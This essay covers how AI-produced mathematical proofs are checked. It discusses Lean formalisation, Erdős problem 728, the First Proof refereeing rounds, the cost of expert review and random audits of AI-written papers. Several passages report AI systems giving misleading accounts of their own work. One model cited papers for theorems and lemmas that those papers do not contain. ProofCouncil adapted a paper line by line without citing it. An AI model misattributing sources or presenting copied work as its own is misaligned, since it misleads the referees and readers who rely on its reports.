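Models seem more useful for finding particular mismatches than for certifying that there are none. GPT-6 Astra Ultra found each of the two Navier–Stokes discrepancies in just over three minutes, after the researchers had told it where to look and that they suspected a problem. The researchers then traced both through the code themselves. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) similarly uses an audit prompt to have a model look for errors, with the standard that the Lean statement should be equivalent to the one in the paper.

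### The cost of reading the definitions

A person can check some formal statements quickly. In a passage quoted in *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, Buzzard describes receiving a 1,076-line Lean file, written by Claude Fable, with a counterexample in algebra. The statement used only concepts from Mathlib, which human experts check carefully. He confirmed in less than five minutes that the statement was right and that the proof compiled.

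The classification of finite simple groups is at the other extreme. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem is that each one either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. Axiom has announced a formal proof. According to Buzzard's post on Xena, the file that contains the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. About 5,600 of those lines contain the relevant definitions, including most of the sporadic groups, which Mathlib doesn't have yet. Reading them at one line a minute would take more than 90 hours, and the reader would need to know both Lean and the groups. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

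Even the formal statement of an unproved conjecture can differ from the intended claim. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that the classification statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. If a mistaken definition had replaced one of the sporadic groups with a different group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and Lean could not have accepted a proof. But this reasoning only rules out missing groups, because a definition that let extra groups onto the list would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove.

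A reviewer could look for that error by proving known facts about the groups on the list. For instance, every group on the list should be simple, and the smallest sporadic group should have 7,920 elements. A model could write these proofs and a kernel could check them, so the reviewer would have far fewer lines to read.

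## What human experts still check

Even when a proof is valid and its formal version matches the written one, someone still has to check whether the theorem answers the question its author meant to ask and whether the result is new. They also have to check that the cited papers contain the results the proof uses, and that other mathematicians can follow the argument well enough to use it. Models can help with all of this, but specialists usually make the final judgment.

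### Erdős problem 728

In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a proving system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for Erdős problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) rewrites the proof in ordinary mathematics and describes the problem as the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved by an AI system working autonomously.

The problem is to find how large the gap a + b − n can be when a, b and n are whole numbers and a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. Here a! means 1 × 2 × … × a. For example, a = 6, b = 5 and n = 10 give a gap of 1, and 10! × 1! is 42 times 6! × 5!.

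Taken literally, the question has a trivial answer. If b equals n, the two products are identical and the gap equals a, so the gap can be any size. For example, if b = n = 10 and a = 1,000, the gap is 1,000. Lean would accept a proof of this answer as it would any other valid proof.

Sothanaphan rules out such examples by requiring a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n for some fixed ε > 0. For any positive constants C₁ < C₂, the theorem then guarantees infinitely many triples with a gap between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. The logarithm is a natural comparison because Erdős had shown that if a! × b! divides n! alone, the gap is at most a constant times log n. But Tao noticed that the new argument also works for much larger gaps, up to e^(c√(log n)) for some small c. So the theorem doesn't give the largest possible gap, and whether it answers "how large?" depends on what Erdős and his coauthors wanted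 to know.

### Whether the result is new

In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had instead found solutions in published papers that Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, didn't know about. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post.

Solutions often recombine known methods, and experts have to decide how much is new. The proof for problem 728 resembles earlier work by Carl Pomerance, who studied a similar question in which a number that grows in the new proof was fixed. Pomerance then extended his earlier work to reach similar results.

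In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 per problem for each model. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and the others solved none. This design reveals failures as well as successes, but Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that it doesn't show how much of a solution already existed in the literature.

Sometimes only the inventor of a method is likely to recognize it. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favorite tricks, replacing a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He had used the trick in a paper with Sabine Braun. Sauer was "stunned" and called the solutions deeply creative, so a result can be original even when its method is familiar.

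### How experts grade AI proofs

*First Proof* (2026) set no formal grading scheme for the February 2026 test of ten research lemmas and left assessment to human experts, who reached an informal consensus online. Nobody verified how much human help the systems had received. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledges that for some problems people selected the best of a few attempts to present.

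In *RMA*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used a stricter procedure to grade their own system on the same questions. At least three experts judged the answers to each problem, in random order and without knowing which system had written them. A proof counted as correct only if the experts all agreed that it was, and a split verdict counted as inconclusive. Their system got eight of the ten questions right, but the official solutions were already public.

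If experts err independently 5% of the time, the rate estimated earlier for contest graders, three of them will all accept a wrong proof only once in 8,000 times (0.05³). But about one correct proof in seven will be inconclusive because the experts disagree.

First Proof introduced formal refereeing in June. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems on ten new problems and recruited 30 referees, who met at Harvard for two days. Two or three referees graded each of the 39 anonymized solutions, and the editors then settled on a single verdict for each.

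| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any objections are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | Errors are easy to fix, or only the citations or writing need work | 12 |
| Major revisions | The strategy may work, but a flaw needs significant repair | 3 |
| Reject | The strategy is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

A revision was minor rather than major if the referee was confident that a mathematician in the field could fix the error and saw no need to check the correction.

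In the published summaries, referees mostly disagreed about how much repair a proof needed. One solution relied on a claim that wasn't in the literature. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof, then debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions. For another solution, one referee wanted minor revisions and the other found it essentially flawless. These verdicts weren't completely independent, because referees could ask each other mathematical questions.

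The referees also used their knowledge of the field to find problems. When asked to prove a result by the geometer Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced it from an essentially equivalent theorem and cited one of Guth's earlier papers for that theorem, but the paper doesn't contain it. In another proof, the model relied on a lemma so strong that even a slightly weaker version would settle an open conjecture. A specialist would expect such a lemma to need a long and difficult proof, but the model only cited papers that didn't contain it.

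Some correct proofs had serious problems too. ProofCouncil, a system built mainly by researchers in Zurich and Aarhus, adapted parts of a paper by Richard Schwartz on Möbius bands line by line. It even kept the labels T, B, D and H but never cited the paper, and a proof assistant would not detect this plagiarism.

By October, AI systems were getting more of the mathematics right. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) describes separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution in the third round. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above. ProofCouncil got nine of ten problems right, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Anthropic's Siege three, and Humanize, which uses an open-weight model, none. Siege declined to answer five problems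 and scored zero on them. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, answering improves the average score only when the system is more likely to be right than wrong.

Writing and attribution scored clearly lower than correctness. First Proof (2026) reports that referees found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for exposition. The problems and scoring differed from those in the June round, so comparing the two rounds doesn't reliably measure progress.

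### The argument from social process

In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have read its proof, looked for holes, simplified it, taught it and used it in other work, with many chances to find a mistake. The three concluded that formal verification of computer programs could never inspire the same confidence, because nobody would read or reuse the proofs.

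DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, apply this argument to OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, beginning with definitions. According to Euler's formula, a solid with flat faces satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F count its corners, edges and faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle has twice as many of each, which gives 4, and a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0. Mathematicians spent about a century working out which solids the formula should cover, which is the kind of question a proof assistant can't settle.

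Another objection is that the checker itself needs to be checked. Anyone who trusts a Lean proof also has to trust Lean's kernel, the compiler that built the kernel, and the operating system it runs on. A false result in a shared library would be especially dangerous, because many later proofs might rely on it.

Finally, they ask what use an unreadable proof would be even if every check were perfect. In their view, it conveys only "verified" or "not verified" and gives a student no method to apply elsewhere. They also think whoever produces a result should have to show that it deserves attention. As a test, they propose that the producers choose one theorem, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send somebody who can explain the result and answer questions.

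### Replies to the argument

Evidence already contradicts parts of this case. DeMillo and Lipton predict that formal provers will always fail on "truly interesting theorems", but Lean accepted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September. They also treat OpenAI's withdrawal of three papers as evidence that the whole automated process is fragile, but those papers had no Lean code, so they show the danger of skipping formal verification.

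A machine also applies the same checks to every line of a proof, however long it is. A person reading the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof at one line a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need 108 years. Human referees can make mistakes too, so the worry about checking the checker also applies to them.

Careful human review misses errors even in important work. *MIP\* = RE* is a landmark result in quantum complexity theory. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* describes a project that used AI agents to formalize one of that result's core theorems. The project corrected side conditions and intermediate error bounds in the published proof and improved one of the theorem's bounds.

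The proof of Erdős problem 728 shows that machine proofs can lead to further results. The systems' final output was Lean code, but Sothanaphan turned it into a readable argument, and modified versions of that argument solved Erdős problems 729 and 401. This also supports part of the 1979 argument, because people had to explain the proof before others could easily reuse it.

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". That is true, but mathematicians also rely on authority when they cite a published theorem without reading its proof. Friedman argues more convincingly that trying to refute a claim develops a mathematician's intuition in a way that accepting a certificate doesn't.

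*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a history of refereeing, concludes that the 1979 paper was right that proofs are accepted through a social process but wrong about where that process would lead. This seems the best reading, since mathematicians as a community can ask for formal proofs and still want explanations.

### AI checks of published papers

AI can also check work that human reviewers have already approved. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five of them, and the mistakes were real in all five. Some were stated theorems that have counterexamples.

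One of the five was a 2023 paper that Castillo-Ramirez had coauthored. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found that the proof of Theorem 17 misdescribed the kernels of certain maps, and added that the theorem still seemed to hold. The coauthor had noticed the same problem a few months earlier, but the published paper hadn't changed.

All five flags were correct, but five is a small sample. Up to 45% of such flags could be false, by the same calculation used for QED's accepted proofs. Castillo-Ramirez also doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

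AI judges sometimes report errors that aren't there. For *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two of the authors examined 29 errors that an AI judge had reported in AI-written proofs, and confirmed 26. In two of the other three cases, the theorem was only about square numbers, but the judge reported the absence of cubes as an error because it had compared the proof with a longer human one that covered both.

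Castillo-Ramirez, who can often confirm a specific reported error in minutes, suggests that journals run an AI check on each submission and ask referees to examine any concrete objections. A public record of known errors would also help, since many are never corrected in print.

### Too few reviewers

The June round of First Proof gives a rough idea of how long expert review takes. Thirty referees spent two days on 39 solutions, or about 1.5 expert-days per solution. At that rate, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would take about 1,100 expert-days, more than four years of full-time work for one person. The model spent an average of three hours on each result, according to Leech and colleagues, and a company can run many copies at once.

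Refereeing a release that covers most of mathematics would probably take more effort than an estimate based on First Proof suggests, because First Proof limited solutions to 12 pages and chose problems for which it could find referees. The larger release would need specialists in hundreds of narrow topics. Some topics have only a handful of specialists, who also have their own research to do.

Requiring a formal proof before a paper is sent for review saves time. It moves most of the work to the producer and lets experts concentrate on the statement, the novelty and the explanation. This is reasonable to ask of a company that releases hundreds of papers at once, but requiring it of everyone would be unfair to mathematicians who can't afford the computing, and slow in fields where Lean lacks the basic definitions. The *MIP\* = RE* project took 63 days even with AI agents writing all the code.

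When there is no formal proof, an expert can read the theorem, the definitions and the hardest steps first. This suits AI-written proofs, because First Proof's referees and QED's developers both repeatedly found routine parts written out in meticulous detail and difficult parts glossed over. But a wrong sign can be in a line that nobody would consider a key step, so this kind of reading is better for rejecting papers than for certifying them.

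### What a random audit can show

A random audit estimates how reliable a whole collection is. Suppose experts choose 30 papers at random from 700, read them in full and find no errors. If 65 of the 700 papers were flawed, the chance of missing them all would be about

(1 − 65/700)³⁰ ≈ 0.054,

or 5.0% after allowing for the fact that the auditors never pick the same paper twice. So a clean audit is good evidence that no more than about 65 papers, or 9%, are flawed. It doesn't show that the other 670 are correct.

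| Result of the audit | Flawed papers among the 700, upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| No errors in 30 papers | About 65 |
| One error in 30 papers | About 100 |
| No errors in 243 papers | About 7 |

At 1.5 expert-days per paper, the first audit would take about 45 days of work, and the last would take about 365. The limits also assume that the auditors never miss an error. If they caught only 80% of flawed papers, a clean sample of 30 could still occur with up to about 80 flawed papers overall.

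The auditors have to decide beforehand what counts as an error. OSVerify reported mistakes in every OpenAI preprint it reviewed, so an audit that counted every mistake would probably find some. Counting only errors that break the main theorem would be more informative. Papers with a complete Lean proof should also form a separate group, because they are likely to fail in different ways, and a good result for them would be little evidence about the rest.
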